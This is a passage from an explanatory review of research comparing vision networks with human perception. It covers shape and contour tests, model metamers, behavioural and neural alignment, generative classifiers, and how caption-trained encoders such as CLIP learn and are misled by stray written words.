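The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model. At each stage of removing noise, the program:

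1. estimates what noise to remove to make the picture more like a wolf;
2. rearranges the pieces and estimates what to remove to make the result more like an elephant;
3. puts the second estimate back into the original order and adds it to the first;
4. removes the combined noise.

A network passes a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs.

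There are nine categories, so random guessing would label both pictures in a pair correctly about 1.2 percent of the time (1/9 × 1/9). A network that used only the pieces would give both pictures the same label and fail every pair. A network might also tell the pictures apart by the seams between pieces, because each piece has different neighbours in the two pictures. BagNets would pick up such clues, since some of their patches cross the seams, but they scored near chance.

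Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Three vision transformers show how widely the scores varied:

| Network | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | From labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | From captioned pictures | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-supervised | 84.1% | 61.1% |

SigLIP and the network trained on labels are the same size and almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. The scores are consistent with a set of 72 pairs, one for each ordered choice of two different categories, of which SigLIP would have solved 56 and the network trained on labels 17. With 72 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 5 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. The best networks had all learned from captions or by self-supervision, and they came close to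 the human score.

Doshi and colleagues examined networks trained on stylised pictures, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and networks that pass on only the strongest responses in each layer. All three methods raised shape bias on pictures with conflicting cues but barely changed the configural shape score. This supports the suspicion that such training mostly teaches a network to ignore texture. Across all the networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so either one accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other.

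The researchers also looked at how DINOv2 solves the anagrams. It cuts a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, and normally each patch can draw on all the others. When they allowed patches in a middle layer to draw only on others within one or two steps, the score fell sharply. When they blocked the nearby patches instead and left the distant ones, the score barely changed. Each piece of an anagram is four or five patches wide, so a two-step limit lets a patch reach only a little way into the next piece. DINOv2 evidently needs to compare distant parts of the picture, as using global shape requires. The short-range limit lowered the score less for the network trained on labels.

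A high score on this test is convincing evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts, but a low score could have other causes. The anagrams imitate paintings in black on a grey background, and a network that learned mainly from photographs might not recognise a painted wolf even if it used arrangement well. Networks that learned from large web collections have probably met many more paintings and drawings. Networks with high scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape, such as recognising objects in noisy pictures, which gives some reassurance that the scores don't only reflect familiarity with paintings.

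### Joining a broken outline

To use an outline, a network may first have to work out which fragments belong together, as people do when a branch hides part of an animal. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 people and 1,038 networks.

The researchers took photographs of 48 objects in 12 everyday categories, extracted the contours and replaced them with separate fragments. Pictures at the 100 percent level had as many fragments as would fit along the contour without overlapping, and the sparsest pictures had 12 percent of that number. Half of the participants saw short line segments that followed the direction of the contour, and the other half saw fragments with no direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. Participants started with the sparsest pictures, so they could not recognise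 an object from having already seen it whole.

The researchers tested the networks in two ways. For the 621 networks that output ImageNet labels, they converted those labels into the 12 categories. For all 1,038, they also trained a linear probe at each level of fragmentation, using 120 other pictures broken up in the same way. People's accuracy rose with the number of fragments roughly as

accuracy = 0.29 × ln(percentage of fragments) − 0.51.

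This formula and the matching ones for pretrained networks give the following approximate averages, where guessing would give 8 percent:

| Fragments | People | Networks, own labels | Networks, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With their own labels, most networks did little better than guessing. With a probe, they matched people on the sparsest pictures, but people improved much more as fragments were added. At the 35 percent level, the networks' average with a probe was about four times chance on the curve from Lonnqvist and colleagues, although they describe it as barely above chance.

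Individual networks differed widely from these averages. Training set size had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and could account for about two thirds of the variation. The amount of computing per picture had a correlation of only 0.33, and the type of network mattered less than either. Networks began to approach human performance after training on about 5 billion images. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human performance without any probe.

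The amount of data may not be the only cause, because the collections also differ in content. Some of the largest consist of captioned pictures from the web, which probably include far more drawings, logos and diagrams than ImageNet.

Both people and networks did better with directional segments than with fragments that had no direction. Direction helps a viewer see which fragments continue each other, so this suggests that the networks were joining fragments into contours to some degree. The advantage of segments was larger in networks trained on more data. Networks trained specifically on fragmented outlines acquired this advantage, and a higher shape bias than networks trained to favour shape. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step in How the Human Brain Perceives Shapes* reports that networks with no feedback from later layers to earlier ones also learned to detect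 contours, and did best with the kinds that people find easiest.

Using global shape involves more than joining fragments. A network that has reconstructed the blade of a shovel might recognise the shovel from the blade alone, without relating the blade to the handle.

### Silhouettes in more than 200 networks

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broader comparison in the journal *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Some pictures were black silhouettes, which keep the overall shape and remove everything inside it. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind was filled with rows of many small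 objects, which kept the objects' internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

Models sometimes classified altered pictures as crossword puzzles, according to Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen*. "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and a network limited to those labels may assign it to a stark black-and-white pattern. Such an error shows that the network failed to recognise the object, but not whether it failed to detect the arrangement of the parts or the whole style of picture was unlike its training images.

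### Why the studies seem to disagree

The anagram and contour studies suggest that the right training makes networks sensitive to arrangement, while Biyu He's group found that every network it tested fell short of people. Both findings can be true because the studies set different standards. SigLIP solved 78 percent of the anagram pairs, compared with 1 percent expected from guessing, so it clearly uses arrangement, but it would still fall short of people if they solved 90 percent.

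An anagram keeps painted details such as eyes and legs, which the network has to relate to each other, while a silhouette keeps only the outer edge and looks unlike almost any photograph. A network could therefore be good at relating familiar parts and still do badly on silhouettes, where the parts have no interior detail.

The May 2026 study *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* also found a large gap between people and networks for outer contours. The researchers put the textures of some objects onto computer models of others. When the outer contour was the only cue to shape, five top-performing networks named the shape in 35 percent of trials, while people did so in 87 percent. The tasks differed, because the researchers told people which cue to name. But even if answers matching either cue had counted as correct, the networks would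 have reached only 61 percent.

The choice of networks may matter even more. Many available networks were trained on ImageNet labels, and BagNet shows that predicting those labels requires little information about global shape. The average score across hundreds of such networks will be poor even if a few trained on billions of pictures do well. Lonnqvist and colleagues found this pattern.

Some of the gap also depends on how researchers get an answer out of a network. With all the fragments present, the average was about 15 percent with the networks' own labels and 44 percent with a linear probe. The two sets of networks were not quite the same, but the difference suggests that many networks had information about the outlines that their own labels did not reflect. Baker and colleagues described this latency problem in 2018. Because of it, tests based only on a network's own labels can make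 the network look less sensitive to shape than it is.

Researchers also disagree about whether the remaining gap calls for new designs. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks that pass information only forwards will stay biased towards texture however much data they get. The contour results count against a strong version of this claim, because the type of network mattered less than the training data. Lu and colleagues' results also count against it, because their ResNet-50 became much better at finding hidden shapes after training on a simulated infant's view of the world. It still missed most of them, however, so its design may still limit it.

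Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the New York University study as evidence that the problem is structural rather than one of data or scale. The study compared existing networks, so it cannot rule out that training on more data, or different data, would solve the problem.

It is also unclear which part of the training helps. DINOv2 solved 61 percent of the anagram pairs without learning from captions, so captions are not essential. Both DINOv2 and SigLIP learned from far more pictures than the ImageNet contest set contains, and the variety of those pictures may matter as much as the training method. Training on several views of the same scene may also help, because it gives a network direct evidence of how parts fit together in space. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that networks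 trained on sequences of such views, along with information about the viewer's movement, match human accuracy in tests of three-dimensional perception.

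## Images that look the same to a network and different to people

A computer screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture differs physically from the light of a yellow street lamp, but the eye responds to both in the same way. Vision scientists call such a pair metamers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes metamers for networks, which are pairs of images that produce almost the same response in a network. People see an object in one image and often only noise in the other.

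Model metamers are the reverse of adversarial perturbations, which change a network's answer while the picture looks the same to people. A metamer looks completely different from the original image to people, but the network responds to both in the same way.

A program can have either weakness without the other. One that labels every picture "cat" will still label a picture of a cat correctly after any perturbation, but most of the pictures it labels "cat" will not look like cats to people. If a program instead outputs every picture unchanged, the only metamer of a photograph is the photograph itself, which people recognise easily, but the program does not recognise anything in it.

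### Making a metamer

Metamers exist because the layers of a network discard information. If a layer averages each pair of neighbouring pixels, the pairs (10, 30), (20, 20) and (0, 40) all become 20, and later layers receive the same value for all three. Discarding some information is useful, since a classifier should respond to a dog in much the same way in sun and in shade. Feather and colleagues asked whether the differences that networks discard are also unimportant to people.

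They made each metamer as follows:

1. They gave the network a photograph and recorded the response A of every unit in one layer.
2. They gave it a grey image with faint random noise and recorded the response A′ of the same layer.
3. They computed the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.
4. They adjusted the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, left the network's weights alone, and repeated this for 24,000 steps.

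The procedure includes no step meant to make the image differ from the photograph. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network's responses to it and to the photograph matched much more closely than would be expected for random pairs of training pictures, and if the network gave both the same label. Each layer computes its response from the previous layer's response, so when the responses match closely at one layer, they also match closely at later ones.

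### What people recognised

The researchers started from 400 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. No participant saw more than one version of the same photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original.

People easily recognised metamers from the early layers of most networks, because these closely resembled the photographs. Recognition fell for metamers from later layers, and for the last layers it was close to the roughly 6 percent expected from guessing. This happened with all ten standard networks in the main experiments, five of which were trained on larger datasets than the ImageNet contest set. People's wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so people apparently saw no hint of the category.

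Four self-supervised networks, which were trained without labels, gave similar results, so labels don't explain the result. These networks were trained to match altered copies of a picture, a method aimed directly at discarding differences that don't matter. A preference for texture doesn't explain the result either. Networks trained on stylised pictures rely more on shape, but their metamers were just as hard to recognise.

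Feather and colleagues also tested two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording. Metamers from the networks' late layers sounded like noise, so the problem also affects recordings of speech, another raw signal.

### What makes metamers easier to recognise

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision network the researchers tried, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs. The test can also overstate how well people recognise metamers, because someone who can make out only a vague shape may still pick the right icon out of 16.

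The evidence suggests that resistance to perturbations isn't what makes metamers recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two altered versions of AlexNet resisted perturbations about equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers, mainly in its middle layers. That version smoothed its internal maps before shrinking them, so that fine patterns could not turn into false coarse ones. The other had a first stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex.

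Other networks generally could not recognise the metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 either. Across 219 layers from many vision networks, people were good at recognising the metamers that other networks also recognised. Each network evidently discards some information in its own way, and adversarial training reduces these quirks. This limits what metamers can show about the features that networks use, because an unrecognisable metamer mostly reflects a peculiarity of one network. Larger adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often mislead several networks at once because the networks have learned the same patterns from the data.

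People might have such quirks too. Nobody can test this directly, because making a metamer requires access to all of a system's responses and connections. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design reduce the quirks a lot, so a recognition system need not have them. That shows the quirks can be partly avoided in networks, but it doesn't show that people lack them.

The metamers are also unlike any picture the networks trained on. Many settings of the weights give the right answers on photographs, and training does little to determine how a network responds to noise-like patterns. A network can therefore agree with people about photographs but disagree completely about metamers. For the same reason, metamers are weak evidence of which features a network uses in an ordinary photograph.

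### Missing the same pictures

Networks that coped better with damaged photographs, drawings and silhouettes did not have metamers that were more recognisable to people. A network can therefore become more like people in one respect without becoming more like them in another. Many researchers instead measure behavioural alignment, which is whether networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures.

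A person and a network will agree on some pictures just because both are often right. Suppose each labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so they will agree on about 68 by chance. Error consistency measures the agreement beyond that. It is a kappa score, like the one for how well people agreed on shapes and textures. If the person and the network are both right or both wrong on 80 pictures, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

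The standard benchmark, model-vs-human, has 17 sets of pictures, including noisy photographs, silhouettes and sketches. Error consistency averages 0.43 between people, but was only 0.26 between people and the very large vision transformer that came close to the human balance of shape and texture.

Error consistency gets harder to interpret as networks improve. A perfect classifier agrees with a person exactly when the person is right, which is as often as chance predicts, so its error consistency is 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculates that the highest possible score on the benchmark is 0.674, and that reaching it requires an accuracy of 67 percent. A network that is more accurate than people may score lower because it makes fewer mistakes.

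### Where networks and people find the evidence

Researchers also compare which parts of a picture matter to networks and to people. In a game called ClickMe, participants highlighted the regions that would best help a virtual student recognise an object. For a network, researchers map how much its score for the label would change with each pixel. They then correlate this map with the participants' highlights.

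In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues compared 84 networks with people in this way and found that more accurate networks tended to match people less well. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, and its maps captured about half of the variation in the human maps. The match was much worse among more accurate networks, some of which responded to backgrounds and watermarks.

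Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in two sets of recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to objects. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's responses to the neurons' activity, then test its predictions on new data. In one set, predictions improved until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, where the predictions explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity. Predictions from more accurate networks were worse. In the other set, EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

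The evidence for a decline is fairly strong, because the decline appears in three separate datasets and the arithmetic that limits error consistency does not apply to them. The cause is less certain. Among the more accurate networks, size, design and training data did not explain which ones predicted the neurons better. The trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, not the average. A map of how each pixel affects the score is an imperfect guide to what a network relies on, because it shows the effect of tiny changes, not of removing a region.

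Networks can be accurate while using the same image regions as people. A method called harmonization adds a penalty to ordinary training when a network's maps differ from the human maps. Linsley and colleagues report that this brought the networks' answers closer to people's and improved predictions of how the monkeys' neurons respond.

### What predicting the brain measures

A network may predict brain activity well without recognising objects as people do. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they viewed photographs, cut-out objects, and pictures that kept a photograph's textures but contained no recognisable object. The researchers gave the same pictures to five types of network.

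Loke and colleagues then tried to predict how differently people's brains responded to any two photographs. Their predictions were only marginally better when they used a network's responses to the original photographs than when they used its responses to the texture versions. They conclude that networks predict brain responses largely because networks and brains both respond to texture.

This does not show that people recognise objects by texture. Scalp recordings blur together the activity of many neurons, and each picture appeared for only a tenth of a second. Another explanation, given in *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment*, is that the recordings mainly reflect how the brain divides a scene into parts. In that paper, too, networks that were better at categorising objects were worse at predicting the recordings.

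*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) puts the texture explanation in its title. It starts from the observation that better object recognition does not reliably improve predictions of brain activity. If the explanation is right, the decline that Linsley and colleagues describe is ambiguous, because a network could become worse at predicting brain activity by relying less on texture, which would make its object recognition more like a person's.

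Other results suggest that predicting brain activity is too weak a test by itself. Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between how well a vision network predicted brain activity and how recognisable its metamers were. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to create images meant to control how strongly neurons fire. Like metamers, these images revealed differences that ordinary pictures had not.

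In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) changed the appearance of things in videos while preserving their motion. People and neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex were robust to this change, but most video recognition networks were not. Networks that learn by prediction most closely resembled the neurons, but none of the networks reproduced the neurons' shift from responding mainly to appearance at first to responding later to motion regardless of appearance.

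### Training on human judgements

Researchers can also train a network directly on how people compare things. In a typical task, people see three pictures, such as a dog, a cat and a sofa, and choose the odd one out. The network's choice is the picture left over after the two with the most similar vectors are paired.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher network to imitate such judgements, then used it to fine-tune other vision networks. The fine-tuned networks matched people's similarity judgements better, and also did better on several other tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of images.

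Along with harmonization, this is good evidence that networks can become more like people without becoming less useful. Some of the improvement is expected, because the networks were trained on the kind of judgement used in the test, but the gains on other tasks are not. The judgements concern recognisable pictures, so they provide little evidence about whether the networks would still respond to noise as if it were a bird.

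### Generative classifiers and blurred pictures

An ordinary classifier predicts a label directly from a picture. A generative classifier measures how well each possible label accounts for the picture. Imagen, Google's image generator, was built to produce pictures from text but can also classify them this way. Researchers add noise to a picture, have Imagen remove the noise once with the description "cat" and once with "dog", and choose the label that gives the smaller error.

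Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos reported in 2023 that Imagen behaved more like people than any earlier model, with a shape bias of 99 percent and an error consistency of 0.31. They suggested that this might be because it learned to generate pictures, or because of the noise used in training. The first explanation would have supported a long-standing theory that human vision relies on an internal model of how scenes produce images.

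*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, published in February 2026, gives a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. A low-pass filter also removes fine detail, by keeping the broad changes in brightness and removing the rapid ones. The researchers either shrank or blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP, an ordinary vision model trained on captioned pictures, but did not retrain it.

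| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Simply shrinking the pictures let OpenCLIP overtake Imagen on error consistency and nearly match it on shape bias. Blurring halved the gap in error consistency that Imagen had left. Blur raised both measures in almost all the models tested, not just OpenCLIP.

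The researchers chose the best amount of blur by testing different amounts on the benchmark itself, which could have inflated the result. But they also had an independent reason to expect blur to help, because the eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing remove fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, as in this benchmark. A filter based directly on measurements of human sight gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur.

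So Imagen's scores are no longer good evidence that generative training makes vision more like a person's. Part of the difference between people and ordinary networks on this benchmark also comes from the test conditions, because the networks received detail that people could hardly see in the time available. Blurring the images lowers the networks' accuracy, which shows that they use this detail. It is unknown how blur would affect the comparison if people had longer to look.

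### Between generating and classifying

The blurring result does not show that generative training has no effect. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested this by varying the training goal and keeping the design and data the same. They used a type of network whose scores for the labels serve two purposes. The differences between the scores give the probability of each label, as in any classifier. Their overall size gives the probability of the picture itself:

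probability of picture x ∝ Σ exp(score of each label for x).

Adding 10 to every score leaves the label probabilities unchanged, but makes the picture about 22,000 times as probable. One network can therefore learn both to classify pictures and to judge how likely a picture is. The training goal, which the procedure tries to make as large as possible, is

α × (log probability of the pictures) + (1 − α) × (log probability of their labels),

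with the two parts rescaled to have similar influence. At α = 0 the network only learns to classify, and at α = 1 it only learns what pictures are like.

The researchers compared networks at 11 values of α with people on six tests, and on every test a mixture of classification and generation came closest to people. One test was about how glossy surfaces look. An earlier study had found that a generative network predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a classifier, but the two networks had different designs. When the design was the same, pure classification predicted the judgements better than pure generation, and an equal mixture predicted them better than either of the earlier networks.

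The failure of pure generation is limited evidence, at least on tests that require labels, because a network with α = 1 has not learned to assign them. The advantage of mixtures over pure classification is better evidence. Shape bias, for example, rose steadily with α and reached nearly 70 percent in the best mixtures. All the networks in that test received pictures in the same form, so differences in input blur cannot explain the rise. The mixtures still had lower error consistency with people than Imagen, which was trained on far more varied data.

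The best value of α was about 0.3 for matching the regions that people highlight in ClickMe, and about 0.8 for matching how often people disagree about an ambiguous picture. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that choosing useful regions depends more on telling categories apart, while recognising ambiguity depends more on knowing what pictures usually look like. They have not yet tested this explanation.

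## Learning to recognise images from captions

Photographs on the web often come with a short caption, such as "our dog asleep on the sofa". The caption names objects and categories that are not marked in the pixels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used 400 million captioned pictures to train CLIP, a system that learns which caption belongs to which picture.

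Radford and colleagues recount that Joulin and colleagues trained convolutional networks in 2016 to predict the words in captions, and that the resulting features were about as useful as those from ImageNet labels. CLIP later made the approach work on a much larger scale, and many vision-language models now use its vision encoder or a similar one, such as SigLIP's.

### Matching three pictures with three captions

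CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and another that turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP measures the similarity between a picture and a caption as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a training batch contains three pictures and their captions. That gives nine similarity scores, which early in training might look like this:

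| | "a dog asleep on a sofa" | "a red bus in the rain" | "lemons in a bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Picture of the bus | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Picture of the lemons | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Training raises the three scores on the diagonal, where picture and caption belong together, and lowers the other six. It treats each row as a small classification problem in which the captions are the possible labels:

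loss for a picture = −ln [exp(s × similarity to its own caption) / Σ exp(s × similarity to each caption)].

Training also adjusts the multiplier s. If s is 10, the picture of the lemons gets a probability of 31 percent for its own caption and 51 percent for the dog's. The gradient has the same form as for the four-pixel classifier, so it pushes the score for the lemons' caption up with a strength of 0.69, and the scores for the dog's and the bus's captions down with strengths of 0.51 and 0.19.

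The procedure then does the same for each column, treating the pictures as possible labels for the caption, and averages the results. The loss for this batch is 0.66, compared with 1.10 for giving all three options equal probability.

Colour alone could separate lemons from a red bus. But the real batches contained 32,768 pairs, which give about a billion scores. Some of those captions will describe other yellow things or other bowls, so the encoder needs finer distinctions to pick out the right one. For a picture of a dog on a sofa, a large batch will also contain captions describing other dogs on other sofas, and training lowers their scores too, even though they would fit the picture.

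CLIP can then classify pictures without any labelled examples. Someone types a description for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and the program chooses the description whose vector is most similar to the picture's. This method was 76.2 percent accurate on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on the contest's 1.2 million labelled pictures. To change the labels, the user only has to type new descriptions. The 400 million captions are themselves a kind of label, though, and many of them must name ImageNet's categories.

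### What a caption supplies and what it omits

A poodle and a greyhound look quite different, and a self-supervised network that matches altered copies of one picture is not directly trained to group them. Captions provide that training signal, because people write "dog" under both. A caption also reflects somebody's judgement of what matters in the scene, which Levine thought raw video lacked.

Someone who captions a photo "our dog asleep on the sofa" has no reason to add that the dog faces left, that there are three cushions or that the camera was at knee height. CLIP's training uses a detail only if it helps to tell the right caption from the others in the batch. The encoder would therefore learn left from right only from captions that mention direction, in batches where that word decides the match. Such cases are rare, so an encoder can discard direction and still match almost all images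 to their captions. Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, found it weak at counting objects and at judging how far away things are.

### Captions and the choice of features

Some evidence suggests that learning from language makes a network use cues more as people do. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from photographs and found that, of the 12 networks they tested, CLIP came closest to people overall. Without local shape, it kept 75.8 percent of its accuracy, compared with 76.3 percent for people and 63.6 percent for an ordinary vision transformer of the same size. CLIP was also closest to people when they removed global shape or texture, but EfficientNet was slightly closer when they removed colour.

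CLIP was the only caption-trained network in that comparison, and it had trained on far more pictures than most of the others. DeiT, a vision transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet without captions, kept 73.0 percent of its accuracy without local shape. A better training recipe could therefore explain most of CLIP's lead over the ordinary transformer.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, kept the pictures the same and added language to ordinary training with labels. They used no captions. In their explicit method, a language model whose weights stay fixed turns a written description of each category into a vector. The training procedure then compares every two pictures in a batch and adds a penalty:

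loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (similarity of the two pictures' features − similarity of their categories' descriptions)²,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the descriptions of "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.7 but the features of a cat picture and a dog picture have a similarity of only 0.2, that pair adds 0.25 to the average. In the implicit method there are no descriptions. The picture's features simply pass through one fixed block of a language model on their way to the classifier.

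Both methods made networks less dependent on misleading cues. In one test, the training photographs mostly showed women with blonde hair and men with other hair colours, so hair colour predicted sex. An ordinary network correctly classified 27.7 percent of the women who were not blonde, compared with 47.7 percent for the explicit method and 53.8 percent for the implicit one. Both methods also made networks rely more on shape and less on texture in pictures where the two conflict.

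The shortcuts remained. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed against land rose only from 12.5 percent to 18.2 and 20.2 percent. The experiments mostly used small networks and small collections of pictures. The implicit method also used a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), which may explain part of its effect.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP that respond to a concept in almost any form. According to OpenAI, one of them responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

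As a result, text or symbols in an image can make CLIP mislabel it. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP labelled an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture. It also labelled a poodle as a piggy bank when the picture contained dollar signs.

CLIP's developers did not set out to teach it to read, but reading helps it match images to captions, because pictures on the web often show packaging, signs or book covers whose words also appear in the caption. A note attached to an object can therefore mislead CLIP about what the object is. Unlike a faint adversarial pattern, the note is as easy for people to read as it is for CLIP, but people don't take it for the object's name.

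These errors occur partly because of the available labels, since neither "apple" nor "iPod" fully describes an apple with a note on it. More careful descriptions make the errors much rarer, so CLIP's vector evidently still contains information about the apple.

Later encoders make the same mistake less often. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 660 kinds of object beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them, and had 99 encoders choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. A large version of OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.1 percent of the time with the writing covered up but only 40.1 percent with it visible, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A SigLIP encoder fell from 99.2 to 81.4 percent. On average, the encoders' accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points.

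The size of the encoder made no clear difference, but the training data did. One design scored 88.7 percent after training on an unfiltered web collection. It scored 71.2 percent when the collection included only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches. A filter of this kind probably favours pictures that display the words of their own captions, and so passes the weakness on to the next encoder. (A high score on this test isn't always a good sign, because an encoder that cannot read at all would also pass.)

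Stray words in an image can mislead CLIP, but this problem can be reduced without retraining. *Dyslexify* traces it to certain attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers, and switching these off improved performance by up to 22 percent. This suggests that the rest of the network carries usable information about the object. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026) reports that stray words still mislead the CLIP encoders inside modern vision-language models, and that a similar intervention helps there.

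### Different pictures with almost the same vector

If CLIP discards what captions leave out, it should give nearly the same vector to some pictures that look plainly different to a person. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for such pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They kept pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7 percent of them correctly.

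The differences fell into nine groups. For each group, Tong and colleagues assembled 15 pairs of pictures with short descriptions, and counted a pair as correct only if the encoder matched both pictures to the right descriptions. Guessing each match at random would give a score of about 25 percent. The table compares OpenAI's CLIP with two later caption-trained encoders, SigLIP and DFN, each with about twice as many weights as CLIP.

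| What differs | OpenAI's CLIP | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction the object faces | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Presence of a particular detail | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| State or condition | 20.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Number of objects | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Position | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Physical structure | 20.0% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
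| Text | 6.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Average | 19.3% | 37.8% | 39.3% |

DFN had the highest average of the ten encoders tested, which were those available by January 2024. The later encoders improved most on state, which captions often mention, and on viewpoint, which they rarely mention. These encoders still did little or no better than chance on direction and position. A single pair changes a score by 6.7 points, so small differences within a row are not meaningful.

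The researchers' choice of pairs exaggerates CLIP's weakness. They looked for pictures that one version of OpenAI's CLIP confuses and DINOv2 does not, so CLIP was bound to do badly. Later encoders may do better partly because the pairs weren't chosen to confuse them. Conversely, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, found pairs that an image-only encoder rates as similar and CLIP does not, typically pictures of different things in similar colours or styles. Their image-only encoder was also less sensitive than CLIP to changes of orientation, so learning without captions doesn't guarantee that a network keeps what captions omit.

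With a cosine of 0.95, the two vectors are still about 18 degrees apart. They may therefore contain the missing detail in a weak form that a system trained on the vectors could detect, even though CLIP's comparison with text cannot use it.

### The same pictures with and without captions

The original CLIP learned from 400 million pictures, while DINO, the image-only method that preceded DINOv2, learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million. Because of this difference, CLIP's success does not prove that captions are necessary. Liu and colleagues removed the difference by training both methods on the same 10 million pictures, with the same network design and number of passes through the data. They tested the encoders with linear probes, then attached them to a language model and tested them on questions about pictures.

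| Test | With captions (CLIP) | Images only (DINO) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Kinds of flower | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
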